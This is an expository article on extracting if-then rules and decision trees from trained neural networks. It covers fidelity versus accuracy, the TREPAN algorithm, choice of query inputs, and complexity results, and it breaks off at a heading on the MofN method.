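# Extracting symbolic rules from trained neural networks, and testing whether the rules match the network

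## What rule extraction is, and the two purposes it can serve

Rule extraction produces a symbolic description of a trained neural network, such as a set of if-then rules or a decision tree, that should behave as the network does. Researchers have worked on the problem since the late 1980s, mainly because neural networks often predict well but their outputs come with no usable explanation. The extracted description is a surrogate, a simpler model that is used in place of the network or offered as an explanation of it. The method is post-hoc, meaning that it is applied after training and does not shape the network. This distinguishes it from building a symbolic system, where designers include rules, logic or programs from the start.

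People extract rules either to run them in place of the network or to understand a network they will keep running. A rule set can serve one purpose very well and the other badly, so the purpose determines which tests matter.

### A network as a function

A trained network is a function from inputs to outputs. The input is a list of numbers, such as a patient's measurements, and the output may be a class, such as "disease" or "okay". Layers of simple units compute the output from the input. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed transfer function. The simplest transfer function gives 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples.

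Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to read in full. It has five inputs, x1 to x5, each either true (1) or false (0), and one output unit. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9, so the output is 1 exactly when 6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 − 9 is greater than zero. Three rules describe it completely:

- if x1 and x2 and x3, then 1;
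- if x1 and x2 and not x5, then 1;
- if x1 and x3 and not x5, then 1.

The output is 0 on every other input. The middle rule holds because the weights of x1 and x2 plus the bias give 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, which is positive, and x3 can only raise that sum while x4 has no effect. Without the condition "not x5", the rule would fail, since an input with x5 true and x3 false gives 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3. The output is always 0 when x1 is false, because x2 and x3 add at most 8 to the bias of −9.

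Here the weights nearly are the reasons for the output. A large positive weight means that an input counts strongly in favour, and a zero weight means that it does not count. This stops being true once a network has hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. Suppose two inputs, x1 and x2, both feed two hidden units, and all four weights are +1. One hidden unit has a bias of −0.5, so it switches on when at least one input is on. The other has a bias of −1.5, so it switches on only when both are on. The output unit gives the first a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1, and has a bias of −0.5. The network then outputs 1 only when exactly one input is on. Turning on x1 raises the output if x2 is off and lowers it if x2 is on, even though both weights leading out of x1 are +1.

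Craven lists several causes of this opacity. Typical networks of the 1990s had hundreds or thousands of weights (large language models now have billions), too many to understand by inspection. Hidden units let the effect of one input depend on the values of others. They also tend to form distributed representations, in which a feature meaningful to a specialist corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Examining one unit at a time therefore doesn't reveal features the specialist would recognize.

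### The forms a description can take

The form of a surrogate depends on what kind of function the network computes and on who has to read the result.

| Form | One-line example |
|---|---|
| If-then rule | If x1 and x2 and not x5, then class 1 |
| M-of-N rule | If at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5} hold, then class 1 |
| Decision tree | Is the ECG abnormal? If not, "okay"; if so, is cholesterol above 200? If so, "disease"; if not, "okay" |
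| Automaton | Start in state "even"; each 1 in the string switches between "even" and "odd"; accept if the string ends in "even" |
| Formula | y = 0.5·x1² − 3·x2 |
| Program | Sort the list, then return its second item |

An M-of-N rule holds when at least M of N listed conditions hold, and it can replace many if-then rules. Craven's three rules become one, which requires x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}. A condition such as "at least 5 of these 10" would otherwise need 252 if-then rules. Automata suit recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward, and formulas suit networks that output a quantity.

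*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) adds two kinds of rule to the list. Fuzzy rules use graded terms ("if X is high and Y is low"), and oblique rules put conditions on weighted sums of inputs ("if 2·X1 + 3·X2 < 7"). Oblique rules show that a symbolic description is not always readable. A single unit of a network is already a condition on a weighted sum, so an oblique rule over all the inputs may only restate that unit.

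### Origins, and the 1995 taxonomy

Early expert systems, programs that drew conclusions in a specialist field from stored knowledge, relied on rules that somebody had to obtain from a human expert and then debug. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, replaced these rules with a small trained network, stored as a matrix of integers. MACIE, the program that used this matrix, could still justify its conclusions to a user with if-then rules, even though its knowledge base contained none.

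One of Gallant's examples shows where such rules come from. The network chooses among three conclusions, G1 to G3, by picking the one with the highest weighted sum. Its inputs are three facts, V1 to V3, which count +1 when true and −1 when false. The user has said only that V2 is true, which gives sums of 1 for G1, −3 for G2 and 4 for G3. G3 leads G2 by 7, and learning V1 and V3 could change that lead by at most 2, so G2 cannot win. The program then asks whether V3 is true, and concludes G1 if it is and G3 if it is not. Once V3 is known, V1 cannot change the result. "If V2 and V3, then G1" is therefore a correct rule about the network, even though nobody wrote it and no single entry of the matrix contains it.

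Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to Gallant's routine, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues likewise date the earliest method to 1988. Their review covers 89 papers, many of them from the 1990s. Publication then declined and later picked up again as interest in interpretability returned. Most of the methods suit shallow networks.

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), who argued in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. They classify methods along five dimensions: the form of the rules, how the method uses the network's interior, its portability to other networks and training schemes, the quality of the rules, and the amount of computation required. Later surveys have used the second of these dimensions more than any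 other.

Query-based extraction, called "pedagogical" in the older literature, uses only the network's outputs for chosen inputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree in this way. Weight-based, or "decompositional", extraction uses the network's units and weights. It finds rules for each hidden and output unit and chains them together. For example, if the output is on whenever hidden unit h1 or h2 is on, and h1 stands for "x1 and x2" while h2 stands for "x5", the chained rule is "if x1 and x2, or if x5, then the output is on". Mixed, or "eclectic", methods examine the inside of the network but state their rules directly between inputs and outputs.

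The survey set out four criteria for the quality of rules. Fidelity is how well the rules mimic the network, and accuracy is how well they predict the correct answer on new cases. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training sessions classify test examples in the same way. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each, which is easy but only a rough stand-in for whether a person understands them. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) uses "consistent" in a different sense, to describe a set of rules that some network could obey all at once.

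### Fidelity and accuracy as probabilities

Write N(x) for the network's output on input x, R(x) for the output of the rules, and c(x) for the correct output. Let D be a distribution, that is, a statement of which inputs occur and how often. For x drawn from D:

- fidelity of the rules = P( R(x) = N(x) )
- accuracy of the rules = P( R(x) = c(x) )
- accuracy of the network = P( N(x) = c(x) )

An input on which R and N differ is a counterexample. Zhou defines both accuracy and fidelity over a test set, so in practice each is a percentage of test examples. Measuring accuracy requires correct labels. Fidelity compares the rules' outputs with the network's, so anyone with access to the network can measure it on any inputs, even unlabeled ones.

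A fidelity figure has no definite meaning unless D is specified. For example, Craven's five-input network can be approximated by the simple surrogate "if x1 and x2, then 1". If all 32 possible inputs are equally likely, the two agree on 28 of them, a fidelity of 87.5%. But if x3 and x5 always have the same value in the available data, their weights, +4 and −4, cancel, and the surrogate agrees with the network on every example, a fidelity of 100%. On the inputs where x3 and x5 differ, its fidelity is 75%. Those inputs are off-distribution, meaning that they are absent from the data used to fit and score the surrogate, so no test set from the same source would expose the error.

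D is harder to choose when the network chooses actions in an environment, because each action affects which situation comes next. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, considers this case. One can score the rules on the situations the network encounters, on those the rules would lead to if they were in control, or on a selection that matters for a particular question. These give three different fidelities for the same rules and network.

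### Zhou's dilemma

The 1995 criteria for extracted rules include both high fidelity and high accuracy. Zhou showed that the two conflict wherever the network makes a mistake. On a test example that the network gets wrong, rules that copy its output gain fidelity but lose accuracy, while rules that give the correct answer do the reverse. No answer satisfies both criteria on such an example, and with more than two classes, a different wrong answer satisfies neither.

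Zhou had met this problem with an earlier algorithm, developed with two co-authors. It produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one configuration, and rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy under another. The 1995 framework gave no basis for choosing between them. Several other researchers had found that extracted rules were more accurate on new data than the networks they came from. Making such rules match the network perfectly must lower their accuracy to the network's. The full rule lists in *NN2Rules* (2022) agree with the network everywhere, so they have the same test accuracy and make the same mistakes.

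The two purposes conflict only on inputs that the network gets wrong. If the network has a 1% error rate, these inputs are rare, but they are the ones that someone checking the network most needs to know about.

Zhou's solution was to separate two goals that the literature had treated as one. Rule extraction *using* neural networks treats the network as a tool for producing an accurate and readable model. Rule extraction *for* neural networks is meant to show how a particular trained network works. Zhou would drop fidelity as a criterion for the first goal and accuracy as a criterion for the second.

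When the aim is a good set of rules, extracting them from a network can be better than learning rules or trees directly from data, because networks generalise better on some problems. Craven found that where networks predicted more accurately than ordinary decision-tree learners, trees extracted from the networks were also more accurate than trees learned from the training data, and comparably complex. Where networks have no such advantage, Zhou advises using the direct method instead.

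Bewley restates the argument for later work on explainable AI and holds that there is no coherent halfway point between the two goals. When the goal is explanation, Bewley considers rules that outperform the network a bad result, because they can hide the network's limitations from the person studying it. Bewley also collects cases in which fidelity and performance diverged. In one, researchers trained a fuzzy decision tree to imitate an agent in a Mario game. As the tree grew, its reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's, and going from depth six to depth seven doubled its size for no gain. In another, trees imitated policies for driving a car. Medium-sized trees avoided crashes about twice as well as the largest ones, even though the largest reached over 99.9% accuracy on unseen test data.

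*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes hybrid models in which a rule set handles some inputs and a black box handles the rest. Their designers balance predictive accuracy, complexity and the share of inputs that the rules cover. Fidelity is not among the objectives, so these hybrids belong with the efforts to build a good predictor. Despite using both models, they are not the halfway point that Bewley rules out, and Zhou's distinction still holds.

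Practice has followed the distinction only in part. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) still adopts Zhou's two tasks, and observes that related work on tree ensembles (predictors that combine many decision trees) compares methods by predictive performance and neglects fidelity altogether. Comparing methods this way is defensible if the rules are to replace the ensemble, but it does not show whether they explain it.

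### How the two accuracies limit fidelity

Zhou's argument shows that a conflict exists. Simple counting shows how large it must be. Suppose there are two classes, and sort the inputs by whether the network and the rules are right, as in the four-cell table that Craven uses to compare two learning algorithms. Let

- a = the share on which both are right,
- b = the share on which only the network is right,
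- r = the share on which only the rules are right,
- w = the share on which both are wrong.

With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the rules and the network agree when both are wrong. They disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the disagreement rate, which is 1 minus fidelity, equals b + r.

The network's accuracy is a + b and the rules' accuracy is a + r, so the two accuracies differ by |b − r|. This difference can't exceed b + r, so the network and the rules must disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ.

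For the other side, the network's error rate is r + w and the rules' error rate is b + w. Together these make b + r + 2w, which is at least b + r. So disagreement is at most the sum of the two error rates. In one line:

|accuracy of R − accuracy of N| ≤ 1 − fidelity ≤ error of R + error of N

The inequality is guaranteed only when all three quantities refer to the same distribution. An accuracy from one test set and a fidelity from another can violate it even if both were calculated correctly.

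In an invented example with 1,000 test inputs, a network is right on 900 and the rules are right on 960. Fidelity can be at most 94%, because the accuracies differ by 6 points, and at least 86%, because the error rates, 10% and 4%, add up to 14%. The exact figure depends on how many mistakes the network and the rules share.

| Mistakes in common | Both right | Only network right | Only rules right | Both wrong | Fidelity |
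|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 of the rules' mistakes | 900 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 94% |
| 20 | 880 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 90% |
| None | 860 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 86% |

Even in the best case, the rules describe the network poorly. The network makes 100 mistakes and the rules make only 40, so even with a fidelity of 94%, the rules can reproduce at most 40 of the network's mistakes. Someone who studied the rules to learn where the network fails would miss at least 60 of its 100 mistakes. Rules that are much more accurate than a network cannot be faithful to it, because the share of cases on which the two disagree is at least as large as the gain in accuracy.

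The inequality does not work in reverse, so equal accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. If the network and the rules are each 90% accurate, they may agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of inputs.

Fidelity can also mislead when the network and the rules are both very accurate. If each is 99% accurate on the same data, they agree on at least 98% of cases, even if whoever wrote the rules knew nothing about the network. Fidelity at that level is therefore no evidence that the extraction captured anything specific to the network. Agreement on the network's mistakes is far more informative.

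With three or more classes, both limits still hold, but the exact count changes because two models can both be wrong and give different answers. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) separates this kind of disagreement from cases in which one classifier is right and the other is wrong. Rules can therefore fail on the same inputs as the network and still predict different classes from the network on those inputs.

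### Which test for which purpose

Rules meant to replace the network should be judged by their accuracy on held-out data that resemble the conditions of use, and by whether the intended readers can follow them. Low fidelity to the network may just mean that the rules have corrected some of its errors, and is a problem only if someone wants to use evidence about the network, such as a record of safe operation, as evidence about the rules.

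If the rules are meant to explain the network, fidelity comes first, and any report of it has to name the distribution it was measured on. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) studies a network that grades essays, and checks how well a surrogate reproduces the network's scores before interpreting the surrogate. Because the scores are numbers rather than classes, the paper measures fidelity by R², the share of variation in the network's scores that the surrogate reproduces. The best surrogate reached an R² between 0.81 and 0.95 depending on the condition, so it failed to reproduce 5% to 19% of the variation.

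A gap in accuracy can show that an explanation is unfaithful, though accuracy cannot show that one is faithful, so Zhou went slightly too far in calling it useless for this purpose. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses accuracy this way to study networks that make predictions from tables of data. One of its four conditions for a faithful surrogate is that the rule's accuracy be within 3 percentage points of the model's, averaged over 49 datasets. Another is that the rule still match the model after the experimenters intervene inside the model and preserve only the components that the rule names.

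Two models may give the same answers for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that matching predictions do not imply matching attributions, the scores for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. High fidelity, meaning close agreement between the rules' outputs and the network's, therefore supports claims about what the network outputs, but claims about how it arrives at those outputs need separate evidence from inside the network.

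The most demanding use of extracted rules is to prove a property of the rules and conclude that the network has it too. This requires either functional equivalence, meaning identical outputs on every input in a declared domain, or a proven limit on where and how far the rules and the network can differ. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes this requirement from empirical fidelity, which is measured on a finite set of points. Perfect fidelity on a sample is not enough. For example, the rule "if x1 and x2, then 1" matches Craven's network on every input in which x3 and x5 are equal, but differs from it on a quarter of the others.

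## Extracting a decision tree by querying the network

A trained network can label any input, including inputs outside the collected data. Query-based extraction uses these labels to grow a decision tree that imitates the network. The standard example is Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN. Its main difficulty is choosing which inputs to submit to the network, and later methods share this difficulty.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

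An ordinary decision-tree learner starts with all its examples at a single node, picks the test that best separates the classes, and repeats the procedure on each resulting group. The groups get smaller as the tree deepens. Four levels of yes/no tests divide 300 examples into groups of fewer than 20 on average, so the lowest tests are chosen using very little data.

TREPAN avoids this shortage by using the network as an oracle, a source that returns a class for any input. The algorithm first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's outputs, so the tree learns the network's mistakes along with its correct answers. At each node, it generates new inputs that satisfy every test on the path from the root and runs the network on them. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 examples at a node, counting both training examples and generated ones, before the algorithm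 chose a split. Craven raised this minimum to 10,000 in his later thesis.

The tree grows best-first, which means that TREPAN always expands the leaf with the highest score:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network agree. The product is the share of all inputs that arrive at n and that the tree classifies differently from the network, so the leaves' scores add up to the tree's total disagreement with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs with a fidelity of 95% scores 0.02. A leaf that receives 10% with a fidelity of 60% scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. When Craven compared this method with growing the tree one level at a time, fidelity was about the same. The main benefit was finer control over the size of the tree.

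At each node TREPAN looks for an M-of-N test. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the search is greedy. It begins with the best test on a single feature and adds one condition at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. For example, it can move from 2-of-{a, b} to 2-of-{a, b, c} or 3-of-{a, b, c}.

Craven's five-input network, described earlier, shows why this helps. Suppose the root tests x1 and all combinations of the other inputs are equally likely. Where x1 is true, a test on x2 alone reduces the uncertainty about the class by 0.19 bits. Adding x3 to make 2-of-{x2, x3} increases the reduction to 0.31 bits, and adding not x5 to make 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5} increases it to 1 bit, which removes all the uncertainty. The resulting tree matches the network exactly and has two internal nodes, while a tree with single-feature tests would need six.

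TREPAN never uses the same feature in two M-of-N tests on one path. Without this restriction, finding an input that satisfies all the tests could be a hard logical problem.

A node becomes a leaf when, with high probability, almost all the inputs that reach it belong to one class. The condition is Prob(p < 1 − ε) < δ, where p is the true share of those inputs in the most common class. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05. If all the instances sampled at a node have the same class, Craven's thesis gives the number needed as z²(1 − ε)/ε, where z is the normal-distribution value that corresponds to δ. With z = 1.645, this is 52. The test can miss small exceptions. If the network assigns another class to 2% of the inputs at a node, 52 random queries miss all of them about 35% of the time.

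Craven and Shavlik capped the tree at 15 internal nodes, the number in a complete binary tree of depth four. They prioritized readability, accepting that some networks might need a much larger tree for high fidelity.

### What the 1995 experiments found

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on heart-disease diagnosis (303 examples), US congressional voting records (435), and two genetics problems. One was recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins (468), and the other was recognising regions that code for proteins (20,000). They compared TREPAN with two algorithms that learn trees directly from the training data. C4.5 uses single-feature tests, and ID2-of-3 uses M-of-N tests. All figures are averages over held-out test examples.

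| Dataset | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both competitors' trees on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters dataset. TREPAN's trees also had fewer internal nodes, but an M-of-N test combines several conditions in one node, so the next table gives the number of conditions in brackets.

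| Dataset | C4.5 nodes (conditions) | ID2-of-3 nodes (conditions) | TREPAN nodes (conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 (17.5) | 15.7 (48.8) | 11.8 (20.8) |
| Promoters | 11.2 (11.2) | 12.6 (47.5) | 9.2 (23.8) |
| Protein coding | 155.0 (155.0) | 66.0 (455.3) | 10.0 (36.0) |
| Voting | 20.1 (20.1) | 19.2 (77.3) | 11.2 (20.8) |

TREPAN's clearest success was on the protein-coding task, where its tree was more accurate than C4.5's and had less than a quarter as many conditions. On the promoter task, TREPAN's tree had about twice as many conditions as C4.5's.

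The promoter tree also matched the true labels more often (87.6%) than it matched the network it was meant to describe (85.7%). Because there are only two classes, the overlap in errors can be calculated from the tree's accuracy, the network's accuracy and the rate at which they agree. The tree alone was wrong on about 8.7% of examples, the network alone on about 5.7%, and both on about 3.7%. The tree therefore repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes, so it was a poor guide to where the network fails, even though it predicted the labels fairly well. The same calculation gives about 90% for heart disease, 83% for voting and 58% for protein coding.

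Conversely, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that surrogates for networks that predict quantities can have high fidelity but lack the gains in prediction that set the networks apart from simpler models. Several of these surrogates predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

### Where the queries come from

The most important choice in query-based extraction is which inputs to submit to the network. By default, TREPAN samples each feature independently from its marginal distribution, which is the distribution of that feature's values in the training data. It can therefore generate impossible combinations, such as pregnant men in a dataset of patients.

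Such queries can waste part of the tree. In Craven's five-input network, suppose again that x3 and x5 always have the same value in real data. The output on real inputs is then "x1 and x2", which takes two single-feature tests. Independent sampling gives x3 and x5 different values about half the time, and covering those combinations too takes six tests. If the tree has a size limit, the four extra tests leave less room for other distinctions it might need.

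TREPAN reduces the problem by re-estimating the marginals at a lower node from only the training examples that reach it, whenever a statistical test shows that the distribution has changed. Once the tree has split on x3, the examples on each side have only one value of x5, and the new queries will too. Re-estimating can't help before that split. In Craven's experiments on six datasets, the local estimates made almost no difference to fidelity.

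Craven also tried drawing inputs uniformly from the whole space, with no model of the data, which lowered fidelity considerably on three of the six datasets. Using only the training inputs, labelled by the network, also lowered it on three: heart disease, promoters, and NETtalk, a task of predicting the stresses in English words. It made little difference for voting or for protein coding, where the training sets were already large. On the sixth dataset, about telephone-line faults, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95% when TREPAN stopped generating inputs. Craven attributed the rise to dependencies among many of the telephone features, which had made samples drawn from the marginals misleading.

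More queries therefore help only if they resemble the inputs that matter. But all these fidelity figures were measured on test examples from the same source as the training data, so a tree that uses splits on unfamiliar combinations of input values scores lower even if it describes the network correctly there. Craven considered uniform sampling reasonable for someone who wants fidelity to be even across the whole input space. Where many real unlabelled inputs are available, as with DNA sequences, they can be used directly as queries, which preserves the dependencies between features.

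Another option is to model the features jointly. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fitted a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the training inputs. The features are independent within each component, but the mixture can still represent dependence between them. For example, if one component covers short, light people and another covers tall, heavy people, the mixture will rarely generate someone tall and light.

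The components also make it easy to sample inputs that reach a given node. The tests on the path to the node restrict each feature to a range, and the algorithm calculates how much of each component falls within those ranges. It then picks a component in proportion to that amount and draws each feature from the part of the component's bell curve inside the range. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards every input that does not reach the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches the node, this method takes about a million draws to collect 1,000 usable inputs.

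Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with trees that CART, a standard tree learner, fitted to the network's labels on the training inputs alone. They measured fidelity by the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false positives and has a maximum of 1. For neural networks, their method scored 0.956 to CART's 0.949 on breast cancer data, 0.997 to 0.964 on dermatology data and 0.842 to 0.820 on prostate cancer data. These gains are modest. TREPAN was not among the baselines, so the results don't show how much better a joint density is than marginals.

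Bastani and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited samples. This result supports the tree's stability but doesn't guarantee its fidelity, because even the ideal greedy tree may differ from the network, and the fitted density may differ from the real one. In practice, the trees were only partly stable. The researchers extracted ten trees from one model of diabetes risk, a random forest, and compared them in pairs. With 20,000 samples, 67% of corresponding nodes tested the same feature at the same threshold, against 25% for born-again trees. Since a third of the nodes still differed, readers should be cautious about interpreting any single test.

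### Later changes to the tree

Other researchers also queried the network but changed the tree or how it was used. *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, 2008) introduced ExTree, along with related algorithms for networks that output quantities. In tests on 16 real datasets, the extracted trees were again more accurate than trees learned directly from the data.

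In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) replaced the yes/no test at each node with a probability of going left or right, computed from a weighted sum of the input features. This makes the tree smooth enough to train by the same methods as a network. Their soft tree generalised better when it learned from a trained network than from the data alone. However, it is harder to read than TREPAN's trees, for the same reason as the oblique rules described earlier.

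*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also uses soft splits. LIME explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple surrogate to the network's outputs on nearby inputs. As the networks grew more complex, the fidelity of linear surrogates and ordinary trees fell sharply, while soft trees kept a high R². The paper attributes the difference to the boundaries of ordinary trees, which run parallel to the feature axes and fit curves badly. These results apply only to small neighbourhoods, and surrogates that fit each neighbourhood well do not combine into one readable tree for the whole network.

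Ordinary trees remain useful when the user wants to reason with the extracted tree. REASONX, a tool by State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), turns each path of a tree into a set of linear constraints. A user can then leave some features unspecified, add background knowledge, and ask which changes would alter the prediction. When the tree is a surrogate, each leaf has its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the original model gives the same class there. This is more informative than one overall figure because the user can see which rules to distrust. State and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions about the tree apply to the original model only if fidelity is high.

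### When a small tree can be found efficiently

The experiments don't show whether a better algorithm would always find a small, faithful tree when one exists. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) shows that, for arbitrary input distributions, probably no efficient algorithm can. It proves that finding a tree with s leaves that closely agrees with the function is NP-hard, even when some tree of that size computes the function exactly. An efficient algorithm for this task would also give efficient solutions to a large family of problems for which nobody expects them.

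Their proof turns any graph into a function. Each input marks some of the graph's vertices, and the output is 1 exactly when the marked vertices are the two ends of an edge. The size of the smallest tree for a padded version of this function depends on the size of the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge, and finding that set is NP-hard. The result holds even if the algorithm has a complete description of the function rather than only query access. A follow-up, *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024), showed that the problem remains hard even if the tree may be twice as large as the smallest one, or larger by any other constant factor.

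These are worst-case results, and assumptions about the inputs can make the problem easier. Koch and colleagues cite a 2022 algorithm that runs in almost polynomial time when all inputs are equally likely. But *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) shows that much of the benefit of queries disappears if the algorithm must also check that the data fit the assumed distribution.

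TREPAN's marginal sampling treats features as independent. Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) analysed a similar greedy method under the same assumption in *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces*. Like TREPAN, their algorithm expands the highest-scoring leaf first. A leaf's score is the probability of reaching it times the influence of its most influential feature, where influence is the probability that redrawing the feature at random changes the output. They proved a limit on how large the greedy tree can grow before its disagreement with the function falls to ε.

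The bound is very loose for trees small enough to read. If the best tree is complete and has 16 leaves, the bound is (e/ε)¹⁶, or about 10²³ leaves when the disagreement ε is 10%. The theorem supports the general approach but does not explain why TREPAN did well with 15 internal nodes.

The number of queries is separate from computing time. According to *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026), an algorithm can recover the labels that a tree with k leaves gives to n points in d dimensions with 2^O(k) · (d + log n) queries. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of points but exponentially with the number of leaves. For a decision list, in which the tests form a single chain like a list of if-then rules, the number of queries grows only with k².

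Structure inside the network can make the problem easier. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines PAC-distillation as producing, with high probability, a simpler model whose disagreement with the original is at most ε on a given distribution. This is a guarantee of fidelity, as the term is used here. The main result assumes that the network implicitly computes a small decision tree, and that every partial path of that tree, such as "x1 and not x4", equals a weighted sum of the network's unit activations, with weights that are not too large.

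The algorithm has two stages:

1. It starts with an empty condition and adds one literal (a feature or its negation) at a time. After each addition, it tests whether a weighted sum of unit activities reproduces the new condition, and extends only the conditions that pass.
2. It combines the surviving conditions into the tree that best matches the network.

The test in the first stage keeps the search manageable. With 100 binary features, there are almost 1.3 million conditions with three literals, but Boix-Adserà proves that only a limited number can be weighted sums of this kind. The whole procedure takes polynomial time when all inputs are equally likely. For arbitrary input distributions, the time grows exponentially with the tree's depth, so the method is efficient only for shallow trees.

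Boix-Adserà extracted trees from deep networks, but those networks had been trained to learn a decision tree. Many networks compute functions that no small tree can match. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether two points of a graph are connected by a path of at most two steps. A short program does this easily, but the size of a plain decision tree for it must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the graph. Le and Weber instead extract a small tree that serves as the repeated step of a graph algorithm. They guarantee efficient extraction only for graphs of a fixed size, a constant number of repetitions and shallow trees.

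### Tree size against fidelity

Craven's thesis repeated the four 1995 problems with a limit of 31 internal nodes, and fidelity improved on all of them.

| Dataset | 1995 fidelity | 1995 conditions | 1996 fidelity | 1996 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 20.8 | 96.0% | 24.4 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 23.8 | 89.1% | 105.5 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 36.0 | 94.1% | 70.5 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 20.8 | 96.8% | 29.7 |

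The gains came with very different increases in tree size. Heart disease gained 1.9 points with fewer than four extra conditions, while the promoters gained 3.4 points with more than four times as many conditions. Size was not the only change, since the thesis also used ten times as many instances per split and a broader search for M-of-N tests. The promoter trees averaged only 11.7 internal nodes, up from 9.2, so most of their growth was in the number of conditions per test, which a node count doesn't measure.

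Fidelity rose steadily with the number of nodes on the NETtalk data but soon levelled off on the promoter and telephone data. On the telephone data, leaving out the generated inputs helped more than adding nodes. The hardness results imply that a smaller tree with the same fidelity may exist that no efficient algorithm can find, so the sizes of TREPAN's trees are only upper bounds on the size needed for that fidelity.

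Whether higher fidelity is worth a larger tree depends on the use. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, extracted trees of only seven nodes from a model that predicted whether breast cancer would return within 24 months. They had deliberately trained the model with a feature it should not have had, the time until the cancer returned. That feature appeared in all ten extracted trees, and at the top of six, so small trees were enough to expose a gross fault. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) extracts much larger trees from control policies, with about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. A program can check trees of this size, but they are too large for a person to read as a whole.

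## Reading rules out of the weights

Weight-based extraction derives rules from the weights of individual units. The rules for a single unit can be exactly right, whereas a tree grown from queries can be wrong on any input that wasn't queried. But a unit with many inputs may need too many exact rules for anyone to read, and each layer multiplies that number, so most weight-based methods also approximate.

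### From one unit to rules

Take a unit with four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d, that fires (outputs 1) when

2.1a + 1.9b + 2.0c + 0.1d > 3.5

The number on the right is the unit's threshold, which is its bias with the sign reversed. Subset search, the standard method around 1990, looks for sets of inputs whose weights add up to more than the threshold. It starts with single inputs, none of which is enough, because the largest weight is 2.1. Three of the six pairs exceed the threshold: a and b give 4.0, a and c give 4.1, and b and c give 3.9. The pairs that include d reach 2.2 at most. Every larger set contains one of the three successful pairs, so it adds no new rule. The result is three rules, "if a and b", "if a and c" and "if b and c", which together are equivalent to 2-of-{a, b, c}.

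An input with a negative weight favours firing when the input is false, so it appears in the rules as "not x". The method also assumes that every hidden unit is almost fully on or almost fully off, since otherwise a link could contribute any fraction of its weight.

The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so a unit with 20 inputs has about a million. If its weights are all equal and it needs ten active inputs to fire, 184,756 of those sets are rules, and none makes another redundant. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe an early attempt to limit this growth. In 1988, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule but still obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. The limit also excludes any correct rule that needs more than four conditions.

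### How MofN shortens the search

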